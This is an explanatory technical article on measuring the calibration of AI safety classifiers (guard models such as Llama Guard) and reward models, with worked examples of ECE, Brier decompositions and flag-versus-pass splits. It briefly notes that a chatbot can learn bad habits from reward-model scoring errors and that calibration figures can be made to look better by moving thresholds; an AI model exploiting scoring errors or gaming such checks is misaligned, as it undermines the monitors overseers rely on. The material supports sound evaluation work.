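# Calibration of safety classifiers and reward models, split by predicted label

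## What does it mean for a harm score to be calibrated?

A safety classifier assigns a harm score between 0 and 1 to a piece of text, such as a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. The score estimates the probability that the text is harmful. Software compares it with a threshold, then usually lets the text through or blocks it. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the texts are actually harmful. If a calibrated classifier gives 0.8 to a thousand messages, about eight hundred of them should be harmful.

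Several kinds of system depend on harm scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary case, in which a classifier monitors a conversation and either rejects the user's query or blocks the reply. Other systems act while the reply is still being generated. ResponseGuard, a classifier from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), rereads an answer after every sentence and cuts it off once the harm score reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, along with 28.5% of harmless ones. Na also proposes sending the cases with the least decisive scores to a slower model or a person.

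Training also relies on scores. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly, so the chatbot can learn a bad habit from a scoring mistake.

### From two words to a verdict

Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to sort prompts, responses or agent actions into safe and unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the categories that the text violates.

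A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picking one. The guard's first word therefore comes with a probability attached. To turn this into a harm score $s$, Liu and colleagues keep only the two label tokens and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one. With $z$ for the model's raw output for each token:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

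Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.20 to "safe" and the remaining 0.20 to the rest of the vocabulary. The harm score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75.

Classifiers derive harm scores in different ways. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) puts a yes-or-no question to the model for each type of harm and uses the highest resulting probability as the overall score. Even if each probability is calibrated, the highest is not necessarily calibrated for "any harm at all". LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then converts the difference between the two log-likelihoods into a probability. Some commercial moderation services return numbers that look like harm scores but have no such derivation, so Liu and colleagues left them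 out of their calibration study.

A guard flags content that scores at or above the threshold and passes content that scores below it. Researchers mostly use a threshold of 0.5, but operators may want a different one. ShieldGemma criticises guards that output only a yes or no, because they leave operators nothing to adjust. A guard that outputs a number can have the same problem. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before it rules were at zero or one.

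Two possible verdicts and two possible truths make four outcomes. For English-language responses, the model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* gives a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040. Those three rates together imply that about 43% of the test cases were harmful, which is enough to fill in the whole table for a notional 1,000 cases:

| Verdict | Harmful | Benign | All |
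|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 404 | 23 | 427 |
| Pass | 30 | 543 | 573 |
| All | 434 | 566 | 1,000 |

The columns group cases by their true label, and the rows group them by the guard's verdict. Within the columns, the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that the guard flags, 23 of 566 or 4%, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it passes, 30 of 434 or 7% (recall is one minus the miss rate). Within the rows, precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 404 of 427 or 95%, and the false omission rate is the share of passed cases that are harmful, 30 of 573 or 5%.

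Someone running a guard sees its verdicts but not which cases are really harmful, so precision and the false omission rate are the measures closest to what they need to know. Both depend on prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, which is 43% here and may be very different in live traffic.

### Measuring calibration

The formal definition is short. Write $Y = 1$ for a harmful case and $Y = 0$ for a benign one. The harm score is calibrated if, for every value $s$ that it takes,

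$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained on 8 of those occasions (53%), so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single forecast could not have shown this. Similarly, one harmless message with a harm score of 0.9 doesn't show that a guard is miscalibrated, since one in ten messages with that score should be harmless.

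It is harder to verify that a text was harmful than that it rained. For guard models, "turned out to be harmful" normally means that human raters labelled the text as harmful under a written policy. ShieldGemma used the majority vote of three raters. A guard is therefore calibrated to a particular set of labels, and the same model could be miscalibrated under another company's policy.

If a harm score is calibrated, its average among flagged cases should equal the precision, and its average among passed cases should equal the false omission rate, because the verdict depends only on the score. This is a weaker test than full calibration, but anyone with a labelled sample can run it quickly.

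A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, groups cases into bins by harm score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may reflect only a handful of messages.

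Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps and weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{stated}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of cases. "Stated" is the average probability in the bin, and "observed" is the frequency it should match. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

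The ECE depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example of nine predictions whose ECE is 0.104 with five bins and about 0.18 with ten.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the harm score and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the case is harmful and 0.81 if it is benign. Lower is better, and a guard that scores every case 0.5 gets exactly 0.25. The Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and only reliability measures calibration error.

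### Calibrated and useless

If 10% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a harm score of 0.1, regardless of content, is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the messages with that score are harmful. Its ECE is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 it passes every harmful message. Pavlovic gives the same example with pets, where seven pictures in ten show cats and a model that always predicts "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. The harm classifier also has a low Brier score, 0.09, but only because few of the messages are harmful.

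This classifier can't rank cases, which means giving harmful ones higher scores than benign ones. A common measure of ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose every harmful message scores 0.30 and every benign one scores 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 separates them without error, but the scores are far from the true rates of harm, which are 100% and 0%, and the default threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

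Ranking and calibration also diverge in real guards, though less sharply. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards on public safety benchmarks. The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, came first on average AUPRC but eighth on average ECE, at 0.138. Llama Guard 3 came ninth on AUPRC but second on ECE, at 0.095. A guard's place on a ranking metric such as AUPRC is therefore a poor guide to whether about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

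An operator who only wants to block the worst 1% of traffic doesn't need calibrated scores, because the order of the scores is enough. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself, for example to set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, or to decide which verdicts are doubtful enough for a person to check.

### What confidence hides

The ECE formula above does not specify which probability to bin, and there are two conventions. For a two-class problem, *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the probability of the positive class, here the harm score, and compares it with the share of positives. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers that choose among many classes, with no single positive class. They instead used confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, and compared it with accuracy, the share of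 answers that are right.

Reliability diagrams come in the same two versions (*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, 2021), and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises readers to double-check the axis labels.

Most research on guard models defines ECE in terms of confidence, including the work of Liu and colleagues, Lek and colleagues, and Na. *ProbGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that estimates the risk of a reply from its opening, instead sorts the predicted risks themselves into ten bins.

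For a guard with a threshold of 0.5, confidence is the larger of $s$ and $1 - s$. The guard flags a message that scores 0.9 and passes one that scores 0.1, both with confidence 0.9. The two messages go into the same bin, and the rest of the calculation does not distinguish flags from passes.

Suppose a guard scores 1,000 messages. It flags 50 with a harm score of 0.9 and passes the other 950 with a harm score of 0.1. Of the flagged messages, 20 are harmful, as are 70 of those it passes.

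| Verdict | Cases | Average harm score | Share harmful | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Pass | 950 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The guard is right about 20 of its 50 flags and 880 of its 950 passes, so its accuracy is 0.90. Its confidence is also 0.90, so its ECE on confidence is zero. But 30 of the flags are false alarms, where the score implied 5. This 50-point error among the flags doesn't show up in the ECE because the passes are right 2.6 percentage points more often than their confidence implies, and there are nineteen times as many passes as flags, so the two errors cancel.

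Overconfident flags and underconfident passes both mean that the harm score is too high. A guard that scores harm too high across the board will therefore tend to produce the cancellation, without needing two unrelated errors. So will a guard that scores harm too low across the board, because its flags are more reliable than their scores suggest and its passes are more dangerous. Overlooking this second case is worse for safety.

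Binning by harm score does detect the problem in the example, but only weakly. The ECE becomes 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.026, or about 0.05, because the formula weights flags by their share of cases, which is one in twenty. A reader who saw only that figure would probably think the guard was reasonably well calibrated. The full 50-point gap appears only when the ECE is calculated separately for flags and passes.

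In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) use a medical example to argue for this kind of split, which they call top-label calibration. Half of a group of patients are told they probably have one disease and the other half that they probably have another, all with a probability of 0.6. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the first half and all of the second. The average is 60%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 0.6 is the wrong probability for both halves. Since patients always receive the probability together with a diagnosis, Gupta and Ramdas say that a check on the probability should take the diagnosis into account. A moderator looking at a flagged message likewise needs to know how often flags with that score are right, and the guard's record on passes is irrelevant to that.

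## How do reliability, resolution and uncertainty divide between flags and passes?

Separate ECEs for flags and passes show how far the harm scores are off on each side of the threshold. They don't show whether the scores distinguish one flagged case from another, which is what a moderator with a long queue needs. The Brier score depends on both, and a formula from weather forecasting separates them. The formula works for a whole set of cases and also within the flags or the passes alone.

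### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist A. H. Murphy published the formula in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) gives a much shorter one in two steps.

Start with all the cases that share one harm score. Suppose a guard gives 600 messages a score of 0.70, and 40% of them are harmful. The Brier penalty is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 for each harmful message and 0.70² = 0.49 for each benign one, so the average is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. Two other numbers also add up to 0.33: the squared gap between the score and the harm rate, (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.09, and the variance of the outcome among these messages, 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The same is true of any score $s_k$ whose cases have a harm rate of $h_k$:

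$$\text{average penalty at } s_k = (s_k - h_k)^2 + h_k(1 - h_k)$$

A more accurate score would remove the squared gap but not the variance, because a group in which 40% of the messages are harmful contains both harmful and harmless messages, whatever score the guard assigns.

The next step uses the law of total variance. If you sort cases into groups, the variance of the outcome over all cases equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group averages. Here the groups are the scores. Write $w_k$ for the share of cases with score $s_k$ and $\bar h$ for the prevalence:

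$$\bar h(1-\bar h) = \sum_k w_k h_k(1-h_k) + \sum_k w_k (h_k - \bar h)^2$$

Averaging the penalty over all scores and substituting for the inside-group variance gives Murphy's formula:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k - h_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (h_k - \bar h)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar h(1-\bar h)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite the name, a higher reliability value means worse calibration. Reliability measures the same gaps as the ECE but squares them. Uncertainty depends only on prevalence and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the cases are harmful. Resolution is large when different scores go with very different harm rates, and it is zero for a guard that gives every message the same score.

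Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Otherwise, always forecasting the average rate would give a better Brier score. A single miscalibrated probability can be enough to fail this test. In Siegert's example, a forecaster uses six probabilities equally often. Five are exactly right, but the sixth is a forecast of 100% for events that happen 55% of the time. This error raises the reliability term to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 30% would score better.

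A low calibration error isn't enough either. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all reading comprehension, and compared ways of estimating the probability that each answer was right. They measured correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same. They then asked what share of answers could be accepted without human review using each method if 95% of those accepted had to be right.

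| Source of the score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Laya, a separate model built for such decisions | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.2% |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0% |

The method with by far the worst ECE was the only one that could automate a substantial share of the answers. Its calibration error was also easy to fix. Alves and Vermeersch fitted a simple rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, which cut the reliability term from 0.07 to 0.0001 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. After the same rescaling, the Brier score stayed at 0.13 for Laya and 0.15 for the stated confidence, because a rescaling that preserves the order can't improve how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

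### Splitting the terms by verdict

Let $f$ be the share of cases that the guard flags. Reliability is an average over cases, so the overall figure is the weighted average of the figures for flags and passes:

$$\text{REL} = f\,\text{REL}_{\text{flag}} + (1-f)\,\text{REL}_{\text{pass}}$$

Resolution doesn't average in this way, because it measures how far harm rates lie from a mean, and each side has its own mean. Among flags the mean harm rate is the precision, and among passes it is the false omission rate. The overall resolution is

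$$\text{RES} = f\,\text{RES}_{\text{flag}} + (1-f)\,\text{RES}_{\text{pass}} + f(1-f)(\text{precision} - \text{false omission rate})^2$$

The proof applies the law of total variance a second time. Resolution is the variance of $h$, the harm rate among cases with the same score. The threshold splits the scores into two groups, one for each verdict. The variance of $h$ is therefore its average variance within the groups, which gives the two within-verdict terms, plus the variance of the two group means.

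That last variance takes one more line. Write $\Delta$ for precision minus the false omission rate. The overall mean is $f$ × precision + $(1-f)$ × false omission rate, so precision lies $(1-f)\Delta$ above it and the false omission rate lies $f\Delta$ below it. Squaring and weighting these distances gives

$$f(1-f)^2\Delta^2 + (1-f)f^2\Delta^2 = f(1-f)\Delta^2$$

This is the between-verdict term. Uncertainty is also a variance, so it splits the same way. Overall uncertainty is the weighted average of the uncertainties on the two sides plus the same between-verdict term. Murphy's formula subtracts resolution and adds uncertainty, so the term cancels. The overall Brier score is therefore the weighted average of the Brier scores for flags and passes, as it should be for a mean over cases.

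Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has a reliability, a resolution and an uncertainty term. A rule is strictly proper if only the true probability earns the best expected score. Bröcker also compared the resolution of two forecasts when one is a function of the other, as a verdict is a function of a harm score. The resolution of the score equals the resolution of the verdict plus a remainder that is never negative, so no threshold can give the verdict more resolution than the score behind it. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves a new version of Murphy's formula for Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared error. It calls reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

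### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a guard scores 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It uses only four scores, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Harm score | Verdict | Cases | Harmful | Harm rate | Part of reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Pass | 8,000 | 240 | 0.03 | 0.00008 |
| 0.30 | Pass | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.00100 |
| 0.70 | Flag | 600 | 240 | 0.40 | 0.00540 |
| 0.95 | Flag | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.00090 |

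The guard flags 1,000 messages, of which 560 are harmful, so its precision is 0.56. It passes 9,000, of which 440 are harmful, so its false omission rate is 0.049. The formulas then give these figures:

| | Flags | Passes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ECE on the harm score | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.042 |
| Reliability | 0.0630 | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |
| Resolution | 0.0384 | 0.0029 | 0.0299 |
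| Uncertainty | 0.2464 | 0.0465 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.2710 | 0.0448 | 0.0675 |

Among the flags, the scores are off by 24 percentage points on average, yet the overall ECE is only 0.042. The ECE on confidence is even lower, at 0.022, because the errors of the passes at 0.30 and the flags at 0.70 partly cancel.

Flags are 10% of the cases but produce 85% of the reliability term. Their share of the overall ECE is smaller, 57%, because the reliability term squares the gaps and so gives more weight to large ones. The 600 messages scored 0.70 are 6% of the traffic but contribute 73% of the reliability term.

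Squaring gives little weight to errors in scores near zero. The passes at 0.02 have a harm rate of 0.03, 50% higher than their score, but they contribute only 1% of the reliability term. Bröcker's result also covers the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. With that score, these 8,000 passes contribute 8% of the reliability term, and the flags' share drops from 85% to 80%. Someone who worries mainly about rare harm among confident passes may therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

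The direction of the errors also differs between flags and passes. Both flagged scores are too high. They average 0.80 against a precision of 0.56, and the square of that difference accounts for 0.058 of the flags' reliability term of 0.063. Among the passes, one score is slightly too low and the other is too high, so their average of 0.051 is almost equal to the false omission rate of 0.049. The quick test of comparing the average score with the harm rate therefore detects the miscalibration among the flags but not the smaller miscalibration among the passes.

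The flagged messages are close to an even mixture of harmful and benign, so they carry far more uncertainty than the passed ones. The sixfold difference in Brier score therefore doesn't mean that the guard is six times worse on flags. Perfect recalibration would lower the flags' Brier score only from 0.271 to 0.208, which is still nearly five times the score for passes.

A fairer comparison is between each side's resolution and its own reliability term. The guard as a whole passes Siegert's test easily, with a resolution of 0.0299 against a reliability term of 0.0074. The flags fail it, with 0.0384 against 0.0630. Both flagged scores are too high, and replacing them with 0.56 would lower the Brier score among the flags. But that would discard useful information, because messages scored 0.95 are twice as likely to be harmful as those scored 0.70.

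Even a guaranteed limit on the overall Brier score can allow poor calibration on whichever side, flags or passes, has fewer cases. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune guard models and prove upper limits on their Brier scores for future cases drawn from the same source. By Murphy's formula, the same limits apply to the reliability term. The limit for the flags alone is the overall limit divided by the share of cases flagged. If a guard flags 10% of its cases, a guarantee that its Brier score is at most 0.0675 ensures only that the flags' reliability term is at most 0.675, which would allow a typical gap of 82 percentage points between score and harm rate.

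### What the bare verdict tells

In the example, the between-verdict term is 0.10 × 0.90 × (0.56 − 0.049)² = 0.0235. The within-verdict terms add 0.0038 from the flags and 0.0026 from the passes. The guard therefore keeps 79% of its resolution if the software discards the scores and records only "flag" or "pass".

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a concrete way to read such numbers. Reliability and resolution are each a difference between the Brier scores of two forecasts. Resolution, for instance, is the improvement from always stating the prevalence to stating the true harm rate for each score. One can add a forecast in between that knows only the verdict, and says 0.56 for every flag and 0.049 for every pass:

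| Forecast for each message | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The prevalence, 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| The guard's original scores | 0.0675 |
| Precision if flagged, false omission rate if passed | 0.0665 |
| The true harm rate for each score | 0.0601 |

The original scores do slightly worse than assigning one calibrated probability to all flags and another to all passes. Miscalibration adds 0.0074 to their error, while the detail they provide within each verdict removes only 0.0064. This guard's operator should either recalibrate the scores or hide them from moderators.

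The between-verdict term is related to markedness, a measure listed in *The Dutch Draw* (2022) and used mostly in linguistics and the social sciences. Markedness equals precision minus the false omission rate. Dividing the between-verdict term by the uncertainty gives the square of the Matthews correlation, a common summary of a two-by-two table. *Evaluation* (2020) interprets this square as the share of the variance in one label that the other explains. In the example, the verdict explains 26% of the variance in whether a message is harmful, and the full set of scores explains 33%.

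The between-verdict term can be calculated from published error rates, without the scores. For the Llama Guard 3 figures in the previous section, it is 0.195 out of an uncertainty of 0.246, so the verdict alone explains about 80% of the variance on that benchmark. The scores could explain at most the other 20%, and published error rates don't show how much of it they do explain.

This remaining part helps reviewers choose which flags and which passes to check again. If moderators in the example have time to check 600 of the 1,000 flags for false alarms, they will find about 264 of the 440 benign messages by choosing at random and 360 by choosing the messages scored at 0.70. Among the passes, a random 1,000 contains about 49 harmful messages, and the 1,000 scored at 0.30 contain 200. Using the scores therefore finds about a third more errors among flags and about four times as many among passes,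 although the resolution among passes is less than a tenth of that among flags. Resolution squares differences in harm rates, which makes the difference between 3% and 20% look small. Whether either review is worth doing depends on how serious each kind of error is.

The share of a classifier's resolution that its verdicts capture depends on the threshold and the scores. Alves and Vermeersch set thresholds to reach 95% accuracy among accepted answers. Their best classifier accepted 62.1% of the answers and sent the rest to a review queue, where 57% were right. The between-verdict term is about 0.034, roughly half of that classifier's resolution of 0.064. A random forest that read only the text of the questions and answers had nearly the same resolution, 0.06, but it accepted just 22.7% of the answers, and 76% of those in its queue were right. Its verdicts therefore capture only about a tenth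 of its resolution. The rest comes from score differences among answers with the same verdict.

Reviewers also have more information than the score. The messages at 0.70 might all be borderline, or they might include 240 that any reader would call harmful and 360 that any reader would call benign. The harm rate is 40% and Murphy's terms are the same either way. This difference in true risk between cases with the same score is known as grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates it by dividing the inputs into regions and applying the law of total variance again. In the example, two thirds of the uncertainty, 0.060 out of 0.090, lies between messages with the same score. Some of it may be impossible to predict, but a person who reads the messages can probably resolve much of it.

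A larger between-verdict term doesn't always mean a better guard, because the term takes no account of which error is worse. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes two perfectly calibrated systems for spotting cancerous cells. System A gives a probability of 0 to a sixth of the cases, 0.5 to two thirds and 1 to the remaining sixth. System B gives 0.21 to half of the cases and 0.79 to the other half. Both have a resolution of 0.083. With a threshold of 0.25, all 0.083 of B's resolution lies between its verdicts, compared with 0.05 of A's. But that threshold makes sense when a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, and A is then the better system (0.292 against 0.269 on the paper's measure of value). None of the cases that A passes are cancerous, compared with 21% of those that B passes.

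### Bins and thresholds

The proof above assumes that every group of cases falls entirely on one side of the threshold. Real guards' scores can take almost any value, so cases are grouped into bins, and a bin can straddle the threshold. With an odd number of equal-width bins, such as five or fifteen, the middle bin straddles a threshold of 0.5. Ten bins avoid this, but the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 straddles a threshold of 0.55.

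A bin that straddles the threshold mixes flags with passes and lets their errors cancel, which the split was meant to prevent. If a wide bin held both the 0.30 and the 0.70 cases from the example, its average score would be 0.45 and its harm rate 0.275. It would add 0.0049 to the reliability term, whereas the two scores binned separately add 0.0064, and we couldn't tell how much of the error belonged to each verdict. Placing a bin edge exactly at the threshold avoids this problem.

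Bins cause another problem even when none of them crosses the threshold. Murphy's three terms add up to the Brier score only if all the cases in each bin have the same score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that otherwise two more terms are needed. The variance of the scores within bins must be added, and twice the covariance between scores and outcomes within bins must be subtracted. In their data on 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high when there were few bins.

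If each verdict in the four-score example is treated as a single bin, reliability is 0.0058, resolution is the between-verdict term of 0.0235, and the three-term sum is 0.0723. The actual Brier score is 0.0675 because the within-bin variance adds 0.0085 and the within-bin covariance subtracts 0.0133.

Researchers disagree about where to put the extra terms. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because recalibration can't easily remove them. Siegert's method of taking differences between Brier scores puts them into reliability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) leaves them out. It notes that its three terms differ from the Brier score it reports, and uses those three terms only to interpret differences between models. Any of these choices is defensible, but an analyst has to make the same one for flags and passes. The choice hardly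 matters with narrow bins, but these hold fewer cases and so give noisier estimates.

The threshold has a much larger effect. The table below shows the same 10,000 messages and scores at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Cases flagged | Precision | False omission rate | ECE, flags | ECE, passes | Flags' part of reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.170 | 0.010 | 99% |
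| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.049 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.150 | 0.038 | 12% |

The overall ECE is 0.042 and the Brier score is 0.0675 in every row. Two companies could run the same guard on the same traffic and publish quite different calibration figures for their flags if they set different thresholds. A company could also make its flags look better calibrated by raising the threshold, without correcting any scores. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the flags' ECE from 0.24 to 0.15, because the 600 messages with the worst scores become passes, where they are averaged with 9,000 others.

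## Which kind of class-conditional calibration is being measured?

Researchers who report a calibration error "by class" may be grouping cases by the probability a classifier gives to a class, by the class it predicts, or by the true class. Splitting cases into flags and passes groups them by predicted class. If the cases are grouped by true class instead, a guard with perfectly calibrated scores can seem 40 percentage points overconfident about harmful content.

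### Three definitions

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when there are more than two classes. Suppose a guard sorts messages into "safe", "violence" and "fraud". It gives each class $\ell$ a probability $p_\ell$ and predicts the class with the highest probability. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class, $q$ its probability (the guard's confidence) and $Y$ the true class.

Class-wise calibration checks the probability of each class over all messages, whatever the guard predicted:

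$$P(Y = \ell \mid p_\ell) = p_\ell \quad \text{for every class } \ell$$

It answers questions like "when the guard gives fraud a probability of 0.2, how often is the message fraudulent?"

Top-label calibration checks only the probability of the predicted class, and does so separately for each prediction:

$$P(Y = \hat y \mid \hat y, q) = q$$

Calibration split by predicted label measures, for example, how often a guard is right when it labels a message as fraud with confidence 0.8. Most papers report confidence calibration, which does not condition on the predicted label $\hat y$ and so pools predictions across all labels.

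A true-label-conditional error starts from the messages that really belong to a class and compares the guard's confidence with how often it gets them right:

$$\text{error}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|P(\hat y = \ell \mid Y = \ell, q) - q\bigr| \;\Big|\; Y = \ell\Bigr]$$

This answers "on messages that really are fraudulent, how far is the guard's confidence from its accuracy?"

Papers don't use these names consistently. Gupta and Ramdas point out that some earlier papers use "top-label ECE" for the ordinary ECE on confidence. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, likewise use "top-label confidence calibration" for the pooled condition. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, define class-wise ECE as above, but their "class-wise calibration" is a recalibration method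 that fits one function per class. It is safer to identify the kind of calibration by what the formula conditions on, to the right of the bar, than by its name.

### How much pooling hides

In the medical example from Gupta and Ramdas, described earlier, the probabilities for the two diagnoses are each off by 0.4 in opposite directions, so the confidence ECE is zero but the top-label ECE is 0.4.

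Confidence ECE can never exceed top-label ECE. At any given confidence, the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is the weighted average of the signed gaps for each predicted label. Confidence ECE takes the absolute value of this average, while top-label ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at most the second, and they are equal only if no gaps cancel.

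In the 10,000-message example from the previous section, 1,000 passes and 600 flags have a confidence of 0.70. The passes are right 80% of the time (a gap of +0.10), and the flags are right 40% of the time (a gap of −0.30). The pooled gap is 0.05, but the average absolute gap is 0.175.

Gupta and Ramdas measured the difference for four neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE, depending on the network and the number of bins. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, one network, ResNet-50, had an average confidence of 0.545 and almost the same accuracy. But within that bin, it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. In the top bin, which held nearly 92% of the images, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 for all classes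 pooled, but about 0.05 for a class that made up roughly 8% of all the test images.

The errors were smaller than the ratio suggests. With 15 bins, the four networks had a top-label ECE between 0.023 and 0.029. Some of the increase over the confidence ECE may also be noise, because splitting the same images into more groups makes each estimated gap less precise, and a noisy gap has a positive absolute value even when the true gap is zero. Noise can't explain the contrast between 20% and 90% if those bins held a reasonable number of images, but it is a reason to check how many cases each figure is based on.

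Class-wise ECE can be small just because there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same four types of network had a top-label ECE of 0.103 to 0.127, at least four times higher than on CIFAR-10. But their class-wise ECE fell by more than half, from 0.0044–0.0059 to 0.0019–0.0024. With a hundred classes, the average class probability is 0.01, so most of the probabilities are close to zero and their errors are usually small. A guard with many hazard categories could have a tiny class-wise ECE for the same reason, even if its predictions were badly overconfident.

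### With only two classes

For a guard that chooses between flag and pass at a threshold of 0.5, top-label calibration is the same as calibration of the harm score. If the guard flags a message, its confidence is $s$, and top-label calibration requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{flag}, s) = s$$

If it passes the message, its confidence is $1 - s$, and the requirement is

$$P(Y = 0 \mid \text{pass}, s) = 1 - s, \quad\text{or}\quad P(Y = 1 \mid \text{pass}, s) = s$$

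The score determines the verdict, so removing "flag" and "pass" from these conditions doesn't change them. Without those words, the conditions define a calibrated harm score. Class-wise calibration also reduces to this definition, because the probability of the benign class is always $1 - s$.

An ECE on the harm score is therefore already a top-label ECE, as long as no bin straddles the threshold. This overall figure measures the right quantity, but reporting it alone hides the difference in calibration between flags and passes.

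Code written for a threshold of 0.5 often computes confidence as the larger of $s$ and $1 - s$, which can be wrong at other thresholds. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the guard flags messages scored 0.4 and 0.6. The probabilities it gives to those verdicts are also 0.4 and 0.6, so verdict and confidence together still identify the score. But the code computes a confidence of 0.6 for both messages, merging two groups that may have very different harm rates. Binning the harm score itself avoids the problem.

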